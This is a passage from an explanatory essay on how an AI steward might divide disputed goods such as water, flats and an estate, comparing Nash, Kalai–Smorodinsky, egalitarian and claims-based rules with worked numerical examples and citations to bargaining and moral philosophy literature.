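
| Dispute | A reason the steward may not use | A reason it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Orchards are nobler than vegetable gardens | Each has an equal claim to the supply |
| Noise | Music is finer than an early night | Noor works nights and loses sleep |
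| Flat | Jun would make better use of the evenings there | Ivo can't reach his other home |
| Estate | Rosa would play the piano and Sam would sell it | Rosa gave the piano more of her points |

People are most likely to object to neutrality in the estate case, because many families would think the piano should obviously go to the person who will play it. The steward can often reach the same result for a permitted reason, since someone who plays will usually give the piano more points. If Sam gave it more points because he needed the money, a neutral steward would have to count them.

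A steward can easily disguise a reason that neutrality excludes. If it is biased against drumming, it could cite real noise to rule against a drummer. A designer can test for this by changing a person's aim and keeping everything else the same. If the steward lets Mia play the violin, it should also let her play recordings of football crowds at the same volume and hours, provided the effect on Noor's sleep is the same.

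## Dividing by a bargaining rule

A neutral steward can treat Ana's and Ben's claims to the water as equal and still not know how many units to send each. Equalizing resources gave Ana 60 units and equalizing satisfaction gave her about 71, and both are a kind of equal treatment. Bargaining theorists instead list the properties a good division should have, then prove which rules satisfy all of them.

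### What a bargaining rule takes into account

Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) started the field by describing a dispute using just two pieces of information. One is the feasible set, which contains every pair of utilities two people could reach by agreeing. The other is the disagreement point, the utility each gets if they don't agree.

Let a be Ana's utility and b be Ben's. Each unit of water is worth 1 to whoever uses it, so the feasible pairs are those where a + b is at most 100 and b is at most 40. Suppose the steward keeps the tank shut until they agree, which makes the disagreement point zero for both. A different disagreement point can greatly change how the rules divide the water.

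A bargaining rule uses nothing else about the dispute. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that critics object to this. The restriction helps with neutrality, because a steward can't favour orchards if its rule contains no information about them. But the rule also can't distinguish a dialysis machine from a leaking pipe, so the steward has to take such facts into account before applying it.

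People also use these rules both to predict agreements and to recommend them. Nash wanted to predict what two highly rational people would agree on if they were equally skilled at bargaining and knew each other's tastes. A steward would instead recommend a division, as an arbitrator does. A good prediction can be a bad recommendation, since tough or patient people tend to do well out of haggling. Kıbrıs describes a version of Nash's rule that weights each person by bargaining power. If Ana had 70 per cent of the power, she would get 70 units. A steward has no obvious reason to reward her for that, so it should set the weights equal.

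### Four ways to divide the water

**The Nash solution** maximises the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point:

(a − Ana's disagreement utility) × (b − Ben's disagreement utility)

With both disagreement utilities at zero, the product is a × b. Giving Ana 70 and Ben 30 scores 2,100, and giving them 60 and 40 scores 2,400. An even split would score 2,500, but Ben can't use 50 units, so the best available split is 60 and 40. Giving everything to Ana scores zero, so maximizing the product protects people from ending up with nothing.

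If people can pay each other, the rule divides the money gain equally. If Noor pays Mia 75 a week for quiet, each of them gains 15.

Nash didn't begin with the product. He began with four conditions and proved that only this rule meets them:

- **Pareto optimality.** The outcome leaves no room for a Pareto improvement.
- **Symmetry.** If the problem looks the same from both sides, both people get the same utility.
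- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change who gets what.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

In the water dispute, the proof starts with a larger, imaginary problem in which Ana could get up to 120 and Ben up to 80, and Ana gains 1.5 for every 1 that Ben gives up. Scale invariance allows the steward to divide Ana's numbers by 60 and Ben's by 40. Each can now get at most 2, and each gains what the other gives up, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require 1 each. In the original numbers, that is 60 for Ana and 40 for Ben. The real dispute has only some of the imaginary one's options, but this division is still among them, so independence requires the steward to choose it.

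**The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution** gives each person the same fraction of the most they could hope for. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that it is the only rule that meets a different set of four conditions. It keeps Nash's first three and replaces independence with monotonicity, which concerns what happens when new options appear. Ana could hope for 100 and Ben for 40, so the rule sets

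a/100 = b/40

and uses up the supply. Ana gets about 71.4 units and Ben about 28.6, the same division as equal satisfaction.

**The egalitarian solution**, from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), makes the two gains equal and as large as possible. Here it stops at 40 each, because Ben can't use any more, and leaves 20 units in the tank. Kıbrıs explains that the rule guarantees only the weak Pareto optimality used in Sen's theorem, so it can waste water that only one person could use. Giving the remaining 20 units to Ana fixes this and brings her to 60. Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) derives a similar repair for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The repaired rule rescales everyone's utilities, then raises the lowest as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

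**The utilitarian sum** maximises a + b, which is the same for every division that wastes nothing. The steward could break the tie by choosing the midpoint of the tied divisions, which would give Ben 20 units, but maximising total benefit provides no reason to prefer 20 to 5 or 40. The sum also ignores the disagreement point, so in other disputes it can leave someone worse off than if they had refused to take part.

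### Doubling Ben's numbers

Now suppose Ben reports a value of 2 for each unit of water. He can still use only 40 units, and everything about Ana stays the same.

| Rule | Units for Ana and Ben if a unit is worth 1 to Ben | If a unit is worth 2 to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 71.4 and 28.6 | 71.4 and 28.6 |
| Egalitarian, with the rest to Ana | 60 and 40 | 66.7 and 33.3 |
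| Utilitarian sum | Any division that wastes nothing | 60 and 40 |

Doubling Ben's utilities doubles every Nash product, so the same division still has the largest product. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, both his utility and the most he could get double, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The egalitarian rule gives him less water because he now needs only 33.3 units to match Ana's 66.7. Maximizing the sum instead gives him priority up to his limit of 40, because each unit adds more to the total when he has it.

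If the new number reflects only a change of scale, like doubling Mia's figures, the division shouldn't change. But if water really does twice as much for Ben as for Ana, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules leave out something important. Of the other two rules, one gives him more water for that reason and the other gives him less.

Nash chose the first reading. In his example, Bill and Jack barter goods such as a book, a bat and a pen. In the trade that maximises the product, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. That is lopsided only if the numbers share a unit, and Nash told readers to regard them as arbitrary. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out that the classic utilitarian sum assumes a shared unit. A variant, relative utilitarianism, avoids this by first rescaling each person's utilities so that the best they could get counts as 1. A unit of water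 is then worth 1/100 to Ana and 1/40 to Ben, whichever numbers he reports, so he gets his full 40. But this rescaling assumes that everyone's best outcome matters equally.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, offers a moral argument for scale invariance that works even if people's utilities are comparable. If utilities measure what people would pay for a share, scale invariance means that your share doesn't depend on how intensely the other person wants theirs, so nobody gets less just because they want things less intensely.

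That principle is attractive when the steward has only Ana's and Ben's word for how much they care. It also makes one kind of exaggeration useless, because Ben gains nothing by claiming a value of 2 per unit, or 200. But it is a poor choice when there is good evidence that one person needs the water far more. If Ben needs his 40 units to stay alive and Ana wants hers to fill a swimming pool, Kalai–Smorodinsky still leaves him more than 11 units short. The steward should account for such a need openly, for instance by setting those 40 units aside before applying any rule to the rest.

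Scale invariance also doesn't stop the shape of a person's preferences from affecting the division. Suppose Ben's first few units matter much more to him than his last, so that his utility is the square root of the units he gets. He would rather have 10 units for certain than an even chance of 30. The Nash solution now gives him 33.3 units and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution only about 23.4. Under both rules, Ana does better because Ben is more cautious. Kıbrıs reports this as a general feature of the two rules, and adds that under Nash's rule people do best to report the least cautious preferences they can. It's hard to see why a fair steward should give Ben less because he is cautious. For a single good, the steward might do better to apply the rule to the units of water and ignore the shape of people's utility.

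### Should options that nobody gets affect the division?

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules disagree over Nash's fourth condition. Suppose Ben could use all 100 units. The dispute would be symmetrical, so both rules would give him 50. Then he sells some land and can use only 60. An even split is still possible, so Nash's rule keeps it. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, Ben drops to 37.5 units and Ana rises to 62.5, even though Ben wasn't getting any of the units he can no longer use.

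Nash defended independence by imagining that the two people had already agreed on a fair bargain. They should then be willing to promise not to pursue certain other bargains, and such a promise has the same effect as making those bargains impossible. On this view, Ben's sixty-first unit is irrelevant. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, what a person could have had affects what they should get. If a smaller farm means a smaller need, Ana has a point when she says Ben's share should shrink too.

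Monotonicity is also appealing. In Kalai and Smorodinsky's version, new options should not leave a person worse off if the other person's best possible outcome stays the same. Suppose Ana and Ben also have a greenhouse. Either could use it alone, which would be worth 100 to that person and nothing to the other, or they could share it, which would be worth 75 to each. They can also alternate between these arrangements from week to week. Both rules choose sharing.

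Then someone designs a set of shelves that would make the greenhouse worth 100 to Ana and 70 to Ben. The product rises from 5,625 to 7,000, so under Nash's rule they install the shelves and Ben falls from 75 to 70. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, they use the shelves most weeks and Ben has the greenhouse to himself in the others, so each gets about 77. Under Nash's rule, Ben has a good reason to keep quiet if he thinks of the shelves himself, and a steward that depends on people to suggest improvements should take this problem seriously.

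No rule can meet both Nash's four conditions and monotonicity, because Nash's rule is the only one that meets the four, and it fails monotonicity. The plain egalitarian rule meets a stronger condition than monotonicity, under which nobody ever loses when the options expand, but it does so by treating the two people's utilities as comparable. The repair that gives Ana the leftover water also breaks this stronger condition. If Ben's needs grew from 40 units to 100, the plain rule would raise both people from 40 to 50, but the repaired rule would cut Ana from 60 to 50.

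For the water, Nash's rule seems slightly better than Kalai–Smorodinsky's, mainly because it is harder to exploit. Nash's rule gives Ben his full 40 units without any exaggeration, while under Kalai–Smorodinsky's he can get them by the same exaggeration that works when the steward divides water in proportion to reported needs.

### Harsanyi's weights

The best-known argument that a steward should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities is Harsanyi's theorem. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a geometric reason for using such a sum. People can randomise between policies, so the set of feasible utilities has no dents. Through any point on its outer edge, one can draw a straight line that leaves the whole set on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

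The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and weights don't help much in dividing the water. If Ana's weight is even slightly larger than Ben's, she gets all 100 units. If Ben's is slightly larger, he gets 40 and she gets 60. If the weights are equal, all divisions that waste no water tie. No choice of weights singles out the division that gives Ana 71.4 and Ben 28.6. Critch lists this among the open problems, since a weighted sum can direct a machine to a flat stretch of the edge but not to a particular point on it.

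### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. Critch shows what happens when they don't, using an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. The whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

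If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when the cake looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both do better with this bet by their own beliefs, but Critch proves that a robot with fixed weights can't carry it out.

In general, a Pareto optimal machine must use each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person. It must also multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the machine has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Alice gets the whole cake whenever her weight is above two thirds, so she gets it here. When people share the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

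Desai, Critch and Russell built a small version in their 2018 paper *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. A simulated agent moved around a grid with two goals, one for each principal. The first principal believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that one in five would slip. When every move succeeded, the agent headed for the second principal's goal at first, then turned toward the first principal's after eight moves. Each success multiplied the second principal's relative weight by 0.8, so after eight it was about 17 per cent of its starting value.

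In the slippery version, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had considered slipping impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero at once and could never recover. Desai and colleagues also estimated how well the losing principal would expect to do from then on. This estimate dropped sharply once the agent's course, or the principal's own weight, revealed the result, and they warn that such a person may be tempted to stop cooperating.

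### Has the loser been respected?

The same thing can happen with the water. Suppose Ana is 80 per cent sure that August will be dry and Ben is 80 per cent sure that it will be wet. The tank will hold 100 units either way, and their needs won't change. With equal starting weights, Ana gets all 100 units if August is dry, and she gets 60 and Ben gets 40 if it is wet. Ana expects 92 units on average and Ben expects 32, so each prefers this to the fixed 71.4 and 28.6, even though Ben will get nothing if August turns out to be dry.

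If Ben understood the arrangement and chose it, the steward arguably respected him by acting on the beliefs he held at the time. Refusing him the bet because he was probably wrong about the weather would have been paternalistic, and someone who loses a bet can't usually complain that the winner collects.

But Ben's mistake about the weather doesn't make his vegetables need less water. Critch considers reading the weights as beliefs about whose values are correct, but calls the variable this reading depends on a fiction. The gains from the bet are also partly an illusion, because Ana and Ben can't both be right about August and the bet adds no water to the tank. In the cake example, betting even lowers total utility from 40 to 30, if the two people's utilities are comparable.

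The result also depends on Alice and Bob knowing each other's beliefs and having nothing left to learn from them. Critch accepts that this is unrealistic if one of them has seen something the other hasn't. If Ana has a reliable forecast that she hasn't shown Ben, the steward is helping her take his water. Critch also leaves open how to stop people from misreporting their beliefs.

Limiting the stakes removes much of the problem. Suppose the steward guarantees Ben 20 units and lets the weather decide only the next 20. Ana then expects 76 units and Ben expects 36, and both still prefer this to 71.4 and 28.6. This arrangement is also still Pareto optimal by their own beliefs, so Critch's theorem doesn't require anyone to risk everything. Someone who predicts the weather badly could still gradually lose their say in how a house runs, so a steward should offer such bets only to people who ask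 for them and never make them the default.

### What people choose as a compromise

Philosophers usually test rules like these against their own intuitions. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested the Nash product and the sum against other people's. They asked participants to advise a health department that had three proposals affecting three groups of equal size, and to pick the "best compromise". In one version, the proposals would cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

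| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal is best by the sum, and the third is best by the product. Other versions replaced money with days of waiting, travel time or years of life. Some participants saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts.

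Moore and colleagues collected 216 answers per condition to questions on which the two rules disagreed. With numbers alone, 116 answers (54 per cent) matched the Nash product and 37 (17 per cent) matched the sum. With charts, between 145 and 165 matched the Nash product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. One chart showed the sum's choice as the largest area, which should have made that choice look better, yet 165 of the 216 answers still matched the Nash product.

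This is good evidence that people dislike a compromise that leaves one group with almost nothing. It is weaker evidence for the Nash product itself, because a sum with a moderate penalty for inequality favoured the same option on every question in the main set. The word "compromise" may also have steered people toward equal outcomes. Without charts, participants chose the option that both rules favoured only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, so some probably struggled with the numbers.

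The participants were also unusual. All were experienced online workers in the United States, and only 646 of the 3,239 people who tried the qualification test passed it. None had anything to gain or lose from the health department's decision. The study did not include the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so Ben can't use the results to argue against Ana's 71.4 units.

Moore and colleagues asked language models of the time the same questions. GPT-4 matched the Nash product in at least 60 of 72 answers in every condition and never matched the sum. Yet when both rules favoured the same option, it usually did no better than chance. It could do the calculations when asked, but didn't reliably apply them when asked for a compromise. Newer models may well do better, but a designer who wants a steward to follow a particular rule should have it calculate the result explicitly.

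### Teaching an AI negotiator to reach the Nash solution

An AI that learns to divide things by studying human negotiations may learn people's bad habits too. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) points out that people often accept an early offer when a better deal for both is available. A model that imitates them will also accept the worse deal.

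Singh and colleagues' remedy uses a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in small steps to produce an answer, in this case a pair of utilities. Late in the process, the system nudges the pair toward a larger Nash product and away from any outcome that leaves someone below their disagreement point. They then compared the average Nash product the system reached with the best possible one.

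| Data | Without the nudges | With the nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial problems | 24.29% | 99.45% |
| CaSiNo, human negotiations over camping supplies | 5.64% | 54.24% |
| Deal or No Deal, human negotiations over sets of items | 67.47% | 88.67% |

With the nudges, nobody in any of the tests ended up below their disagreement point. That is a large improvement, but 54 per cent of the best product can still be a poor result. In the water dispute, the best product is 2,400. A steward would score about 54 per cent if it gave Ana 85 units and Ben 15, or if it gave them 36 each and wasted the other 28. The difference would matter a great deal to Ben, who would get more than twice as much water in the second case.

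The system also produces only utilities. It doesn't negotiate in words, and someone still has to find a division that gives people those utilities. It could be useful when a steward doesn't know the full range of possible agreements. For Ana and Ben, the steward can multiply the two numbers for each division and show them the calculation.

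## Fixing the starting point and the claims

In the water dispute, the bargaining rules have so far started from a closed tank, with nothing for Ana or Ben until they agreed. Suppose instead that Ana lives upstream. Without a ruling, she can take 70 units, and the other 30 soak into the ground before they reach Ben. The disagreement point is now 70 for Ana and 0 for Ben, so the Nash solution maximises

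(a − 70) × b

With 100 units to share, this product is largest when each of them gains 15. Ana then gets 85 units and Ben gets 15, instead of 60 and 40, although their need for water hasn't changed.

Changing the rule doesn't help Ben. The egalitarian solution also gives each of them a gain of 15. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the most either can gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point is 30, and each gets half, which is again 15. When the tank was closed, switching between these rules moved about 11 units. Under Nash's rule, Ben loses 25 units when Ana moves upstream, and the other two rules now give the same split.

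### What would happen without the steward

The obvious starting point is what would happen if the steward did nothing. The main argument for it is that people have no reason to accept a division that leaves them worse off than having no deal. If the steward offered Ana 60 units when she could pump 70 without a deal, she would do better to ignore the offer. *Getting the Baseline Right* (Viminitz, 2016) defends a baseline of this kind, in which people compare an agreement with what would happen if they failed to agree.

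That is a good reason only if Ana can ignore the steward, and she can't if it controls her pump. The starting point also depends on details that have little to do with fairness. For example, if the 30 units Ana leaves flow on to Ben, the disagreement point is 70 for Ana and 30 for Ben, which leaves nothing to bargain over and raises Ben's share from 15 to 30.

People can also change this starting point on purpose. Once Ana can take more than 20 units alone, each extra unit she could take raises her Nash share by half a unit. A pump that could draw 10 more units would therefore get her 5 more, even if she never switched it on.

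### The pianist and the trumpeter

Braithwaite's *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), an early attempt to apply bargaining theory to ethics, ran into this problem. In its example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the jazz trumpet in adjoining flats, and each disturbs the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their utilities on a scale where each man's worst outcome is 0 and his best is 1.

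| What happens in an evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Both men hate the outcomes in the two bottom rows, but Luke prefers silence to both instruments playing at once, while Matthew has the opposite preference. Braithwaite assumed that both would play if they failed to agree. That is Luke's worst outcome but not Matthew's, so Matthew loses less if the talks fail and can press for better terms. This is called a threat advantage. Braithwaite's division gave Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

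Braithwaite got there by looking for the point where the two men gain equally over their starting point, which required a common unit for their utilities. Suppes (1958), in a review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, admired the attempt but pointed out that the defence of this unit rested almost entirely on the geometry of a parabola, which was unlikely to persuade either musician. The choice of unit affects the result. If one point on the scale above counts the same for both men, equal gains give Luke 7 evenings in 23, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*.

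The Nash solution needs no common unit, but it is even harder on Luke. If he plays alone on a share p of the evenings and Matthew plays alone on the rest, Luke's average utility is 1/2 + p/2 and Matthew's is 1 − 7p/9. Subtracting what each gets when both play, the Nash product is

(1/2 + p/2) × (8/9 − 7p/9)

This is largest when p is 1/14. If the two men would instead sit in silence until they agreed, the same calculation gives p = 13/42.

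| Rule | If they don't agree | Luke's share of the evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite's | Both play | 17 in 43, about 40% |
| Nash | Both play | 1 in 14, about 7% |
| Nash | Neither plays | 13 in 42, about 31% |
| Nash | They alternate | Half |

Over 42 evenings, Luke plays on 3, 13 or 21 of them under Nash's rule, depending only on what would happen without a deal.

Rawls (1958) objected to Braithwaite's method in *Justice as Fairness*, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness." He changed the instruments in Braithwaite's example so that Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays, while Luke plays violin sonatas. Luke then has nothing to bargain with, and on Braithwaite's analysis it is fair for Matthew to drum whenever he likes.

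Rawls accepted that the theory might describe how rational egoists would behave. But he thought it was a mistake to take people's preferences and relative positions as given and then call the result fair. He wanted people to agree on general principles in advance, as cautiously as if an enemy would assign them their place.

The objection seems right for a steward. Matthew gets his extra evenings only because he minds noise less than Luke does, and he has done nothing to earn them. A mediator with no power might still have to offer him those evenings, because he can refuse anything worse, but a steward that can enforce its ruling doesn't have to. In the noise dispute, Mia is much like the drummer, since nothing Noor does in her own flat makes Mia worse off.

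### Legal entitlement and equal division

The steward could start from each person's legal entitlement. Suppose Ana has a licence for 50 units and Ben has one for 20. The remaining 30 are unallocated, and the Nash solution splits them equally, so Ana gets 65 and Ben gets 35. Both can look up the licensed amounts, and buying a pump doesn't increase them. They may also have planned around their licences, perhaps by planting trees that will die without the water.

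But a licence may just reflect who was powerful when officials issued it. If Ana's grandfather got 50 units by bribing someone, starting from the licence gives her an advantage he had no right to. And often there is no entitlement to look up, as when a building has no rule about music.

Equal division avoids both problems. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes later work in which Rawls measured mutual advantage from a benchmark of equality, rather than from what people now hold in a society where property is very unequal, largely through luck. He thought a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that build up over a society's history. In the water example, starting with 50 units each again gives 60 and 40, once Ben passes on the 10 he can't use.

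The case against equal division is strongest when someone's work produced part of the good. If Ana dug the reservoir that holds 30 of the 100 units, starting at 50 each lets Ben benefit from her work without having helped. Equal division also leaves the steward to choose between equal units and equal shares of each person's plan, and, as with the estate, many outcomes can improve on the same equal start.

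Some philosophers have tried to derive a symmetrical starting point from rationality alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that symmetry is a substantive assumption, which a theory built only on self-interest can't justify. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive morality from bargaining, but a smaller one for the designer of a steward, who can openly adopt equality as a moral premise.

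### Gauthier's proviso

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to exclude unfair advantages without assuming equality. He held that people should bargain from the position they would have reached if nobody had violated anyone's rights. Those rights come from a condition he adapted from John Locke and called the proviso. *Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth, 1988) quotes the clearest statement of the proviso, that it "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction which worsens the situation of another".

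There are two tests here, and an act breaches the proviso only if it meets both:

1. Ana worsens Ben's situation if he would be better off in her absence.
2. Ana betters her own situation through interacting with Ben if she is better off than she would be in his absence.

When Ana takes 70 units and Ben gets none, the first test is met because he would have 40 without her. The second test isn't met, because she would have pumped 70 units even if Ben had never existed. So Ana doesn't violate the proviso, and she may bargain from 70. Gauthier reaches the same conclusion in his example of people fishing along a river. Someone upstream who dumps waste and kills the fish below doesn't violate the proviso, because he gains nothing from having a neighbour downstream.

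The proviso stops Ana from profiting from Ben's need. If she pumped another 10 units just to sell them to him, she would gain from his presence while leaving him worse off than he would be alone. This prohibition is sensible, but it does little for Ben if he is left with 15 units.

Hubin and Lambeth think the proviso is too weak in other ways. One version allows people to worsen another's position when that is necessary to avoid worsening their own, however disproportionate the two losses are. Ana could ruin Ben's whole garden to save one of her trees. Comparing Ben's situation with what it would be in Ana's absence also causes trouble when someone worse would take her place. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a cruel slave owner whose slaves would otherwise belong to an even crueller one. The slaves are better off than they would be in the first owner's absence, so on Gauthier's account that owner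 hasn't worsened their situation.

In other cases the proviso is too strong. A bounty hunter who returns a wrongdoer to his victim for punishment profits from making the wrongdoer worse off, yet Hubin and Lambeth see nothing wrong with that. They suggest that Gauthier could avoid such cases by applying the proviso only where nobody has yet acted unjustly. That restriction may suit a philosophical theory, but a steward will often deal with people who have already wronged each other.

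It is also unclear how much protection the proviso gives to property. *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that the proviso leaves people with wide liberties to use things but relatively few rights against interference. If so, Ana may be free to pump without having much right to stop Ben from digging a channel above her.

Treating life without the other person as the starting point for both of them doesn't help either. Viminitz says Gauthier uses a baseline in which the negotiators never met. Ana could take 70 units if she were alone on the river, and Ben could take 40 if he were, but only 100 units are available. Any division therefore leaves at least one of them worse off than if they had never met.

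The candidates give these results for the water under Nash's rule:

| Starting point | Ana and Ben start with | Ana and Ben end with |
|---|---|---|
| A closed tank | 0 and 0 | 60 and 40 |
| No steward, with the spare water lost | 70 and 0 | 85 and 15 |
| No steward, with the spare water reaching Ben | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 |
| Licences for 50 and 20 | 50 and 20 | 65 and 35 |
| Equal division | 50 and 40 that he can use | 60 and 40 |
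| Gauthier's proviso | 70 and 0 | 85 and 15 |

A steward should probably start from people's legal entitlements if they acquired them fairly, and from equal division otherwise. It should be very reluctant to use a starting point that someone can improve for themselves by preparing to manage without the other person or to hurt them.

### People who want others to suffer

Rawls's drummer wins because he doesn't care what happens to the violinist. Someone who wanted the violinist to suffer could do even better. Thomas Cederborg's objection to one version of coherent extrapolated volition involved a small group that wants to torment everyone else. In 2025, he argued that some proposals for an AI that bargains on behalf of all humanity give such people leverage.

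The leverage comes from the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if they can't agree. Suppose the steward would then draw lots and let the winner decide what happens to all the water. If Ana wins, she takes 100 units. If Ben wins, he takes 40 and leaves her 60. On average Ana gets 80 and Ben gets 20, which already uses the whole supply, so the Nash solution is the same split.

Now suppose Ben hates Ana. If he won the draw, he would take his 40 units and pour away the other 60. Ana's average falls to 50, which leaves 30 units to gain by agreeing. They split the gain, and Ben ends up with 35 units instead of 20. If he would also wreck her trees, a loss to her equal to 40 units of water, he gets his full 40.

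| What Ben would do if he won | Starting point for Ana and Ben | Nash division |
|---|---|---|
| Take 40 and leave the rest | 80 and 20 | 80 and 20 |
| Take 40 and pour the rest away | 50 and 20 | 65 and 35 |
| Do that and wreck Ana's trees | 30 and 20 | 60 and 40 |

These figures give Ben no credit for enjoying Ana's losses. He gains simply because she has more to fear from the draw.

Ben doesn't have to threaten anyone, either. An ordinary blackmailer must convince his victim that he would carry out a threat even if doing so hurt him, but an AI that accurately works out what people want will find Ben's hatred without being told and include it in the starting point. The problem therefore gets worse as the AI gets better at understanding people. A very powerful AI could also do far more damage on someone's behalf than Ben could do to an orchard, so the victims might concede almost anything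 to avoid the draw.

Cederborg's fix gives each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences about that person. Ana could then refuse to let the AI count Ben's wish to see her trees die. Ben would still decide about his own 40 units if he won the draw, and the division would return to 80 and 20.

This protection seems necessary in any system that bargains for people who may hate each other, but it requires someone to decide which preferences are about whom. Ben could describe his wish to pour away the water as a preference about a tank. Rosa's wish that Sam be kept from locking her in her room is partly about Sam, and he shouldn't be able to block it. The designer therefore needs a list of rights before the bargaining starts, as with meddling preferences. A broad version of the protection would also exclude kind wishes, unless the person they concern accepted them.

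A designer could instead replace the draw with a fallback in which nobody gets to hurt anyone, such as equal division. That removes this source of leverage without sorting preferences, but anyone who does well under the fallback can hold out for it.

### Starting from claims

A bargain starts from what people would have without a deal and adds to it. The steward can instead start from each person's claim, the amount they are considered entitled to, and decide how much of it they must give up. Courts do this when a bankrupt company owes more than it owns. If Ana has a claim to the 100 units she can use and Ben has a claim to the 40 he can use, their claims exceed the supply by 40 units.

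**Constrained equal awards** gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim. For two people, it works like the earlier rule that let each take up to half the supply and gave the other whatever they left, so Ana gets 60 units and Ben gets 40. The idea is that people have equal standing, and a larger claim only raises the limit on what someone may receive.

**Proportional division** gives everyone the same fraction of their claim, here 100/140, so Ana again gets about 71.4 units and Ben about 28.6. It counts every unit of a valid claim equally, whoever holds it. Creditors usually expect this, and Wintein and Heilmann note that philosophical theories of fairness also propose dividing a good in proportion to the strength of people's claims.

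**The contested garment rule** comes from the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish legal debate. Two people are holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person has conceded half of the garment, so that half goes to the first. They divide the disputed half equally, which gives the first person three quarters of the garment and the second one quarter.

For the water, the steps are the same:

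1. Ben claims 40 of the 100 units, so he concedes 60 to Ana.
2. Ana claims everything, so she concedes nothing to Ben.
3. They split the remaining 40 equally, with 20 each.

Ana gets 80 and Ben gets 20. The idea is that a steward should divide only what people disagree about. Here each also ends up 20 units short of their claim, so one can equally defend the rule as splitting the loss evenly.

Barry O'Neill's *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1982) brought such disputes into game theory. In one of O'Neill's methods, we suppose that the claimants arrive in a random order and each takes their full claim, or whatever is left if that is less. Each person then gets their average over all the possible orders. If Ana arrives first, she takes all 100 units and Ben gets nothing. If Ben arrives first, he takes 40 and Ana gets 60. The averages are again 80 for Ana and 20 for Ben.

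Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (1985) extended the garment rule to larger groups and so explained an old puzzle. A man dies owing his three widows 100, 200 and 300, and the Talmud gives these divisions for three sizes of estate:

| Estate | Widow owed 100 | Widow owed 200 | Widow owed 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
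| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The first row is equal and the last is proportional, but the middle row looks arbitrary. Aumann and Maschler showed that in every row, any two widows divide their combined amount by the garment rule. In the middle row, the first two have 125 between them. The widow owed 100 concedes 25 to the other, who concedes nothing. They split the remaining 100 equally, so they get 50 and 75. For each estate, only one division follows the rule for every pair.

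The three rules match bargains from different starting points. For these claims, if bargaining starts from a closed tank, constrained equal awards gives the same result as the Nash solution, and proportional division gives the same result as Kalai–Smorodinsky. The garment rule is the Nash solution if each person starts with whatever the other has conceded, which is 60 for Ana and 0 for Ben. So a steward that moves from bargaining to claims still chooses a starting point, but does so through the rule and the claims themselves.

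### Inflated claims

If the steward takes people's word for their claims, Ben has a reason to exaggerate under two of the rules. The table shows how much he must claim to get the 40 units he can use, and what happens if Ana claims 200.

| Rule | Honest result for Ana and Ben | Ben's claim that gets him 40 | Ana's share if she claims 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 60 and 40 | 40 | 60 |
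| Proportional division | 71.4 and 28.6 | about 67 | about 83.3 |
| Contested garment | 80 and 20 | 80 | 80 |

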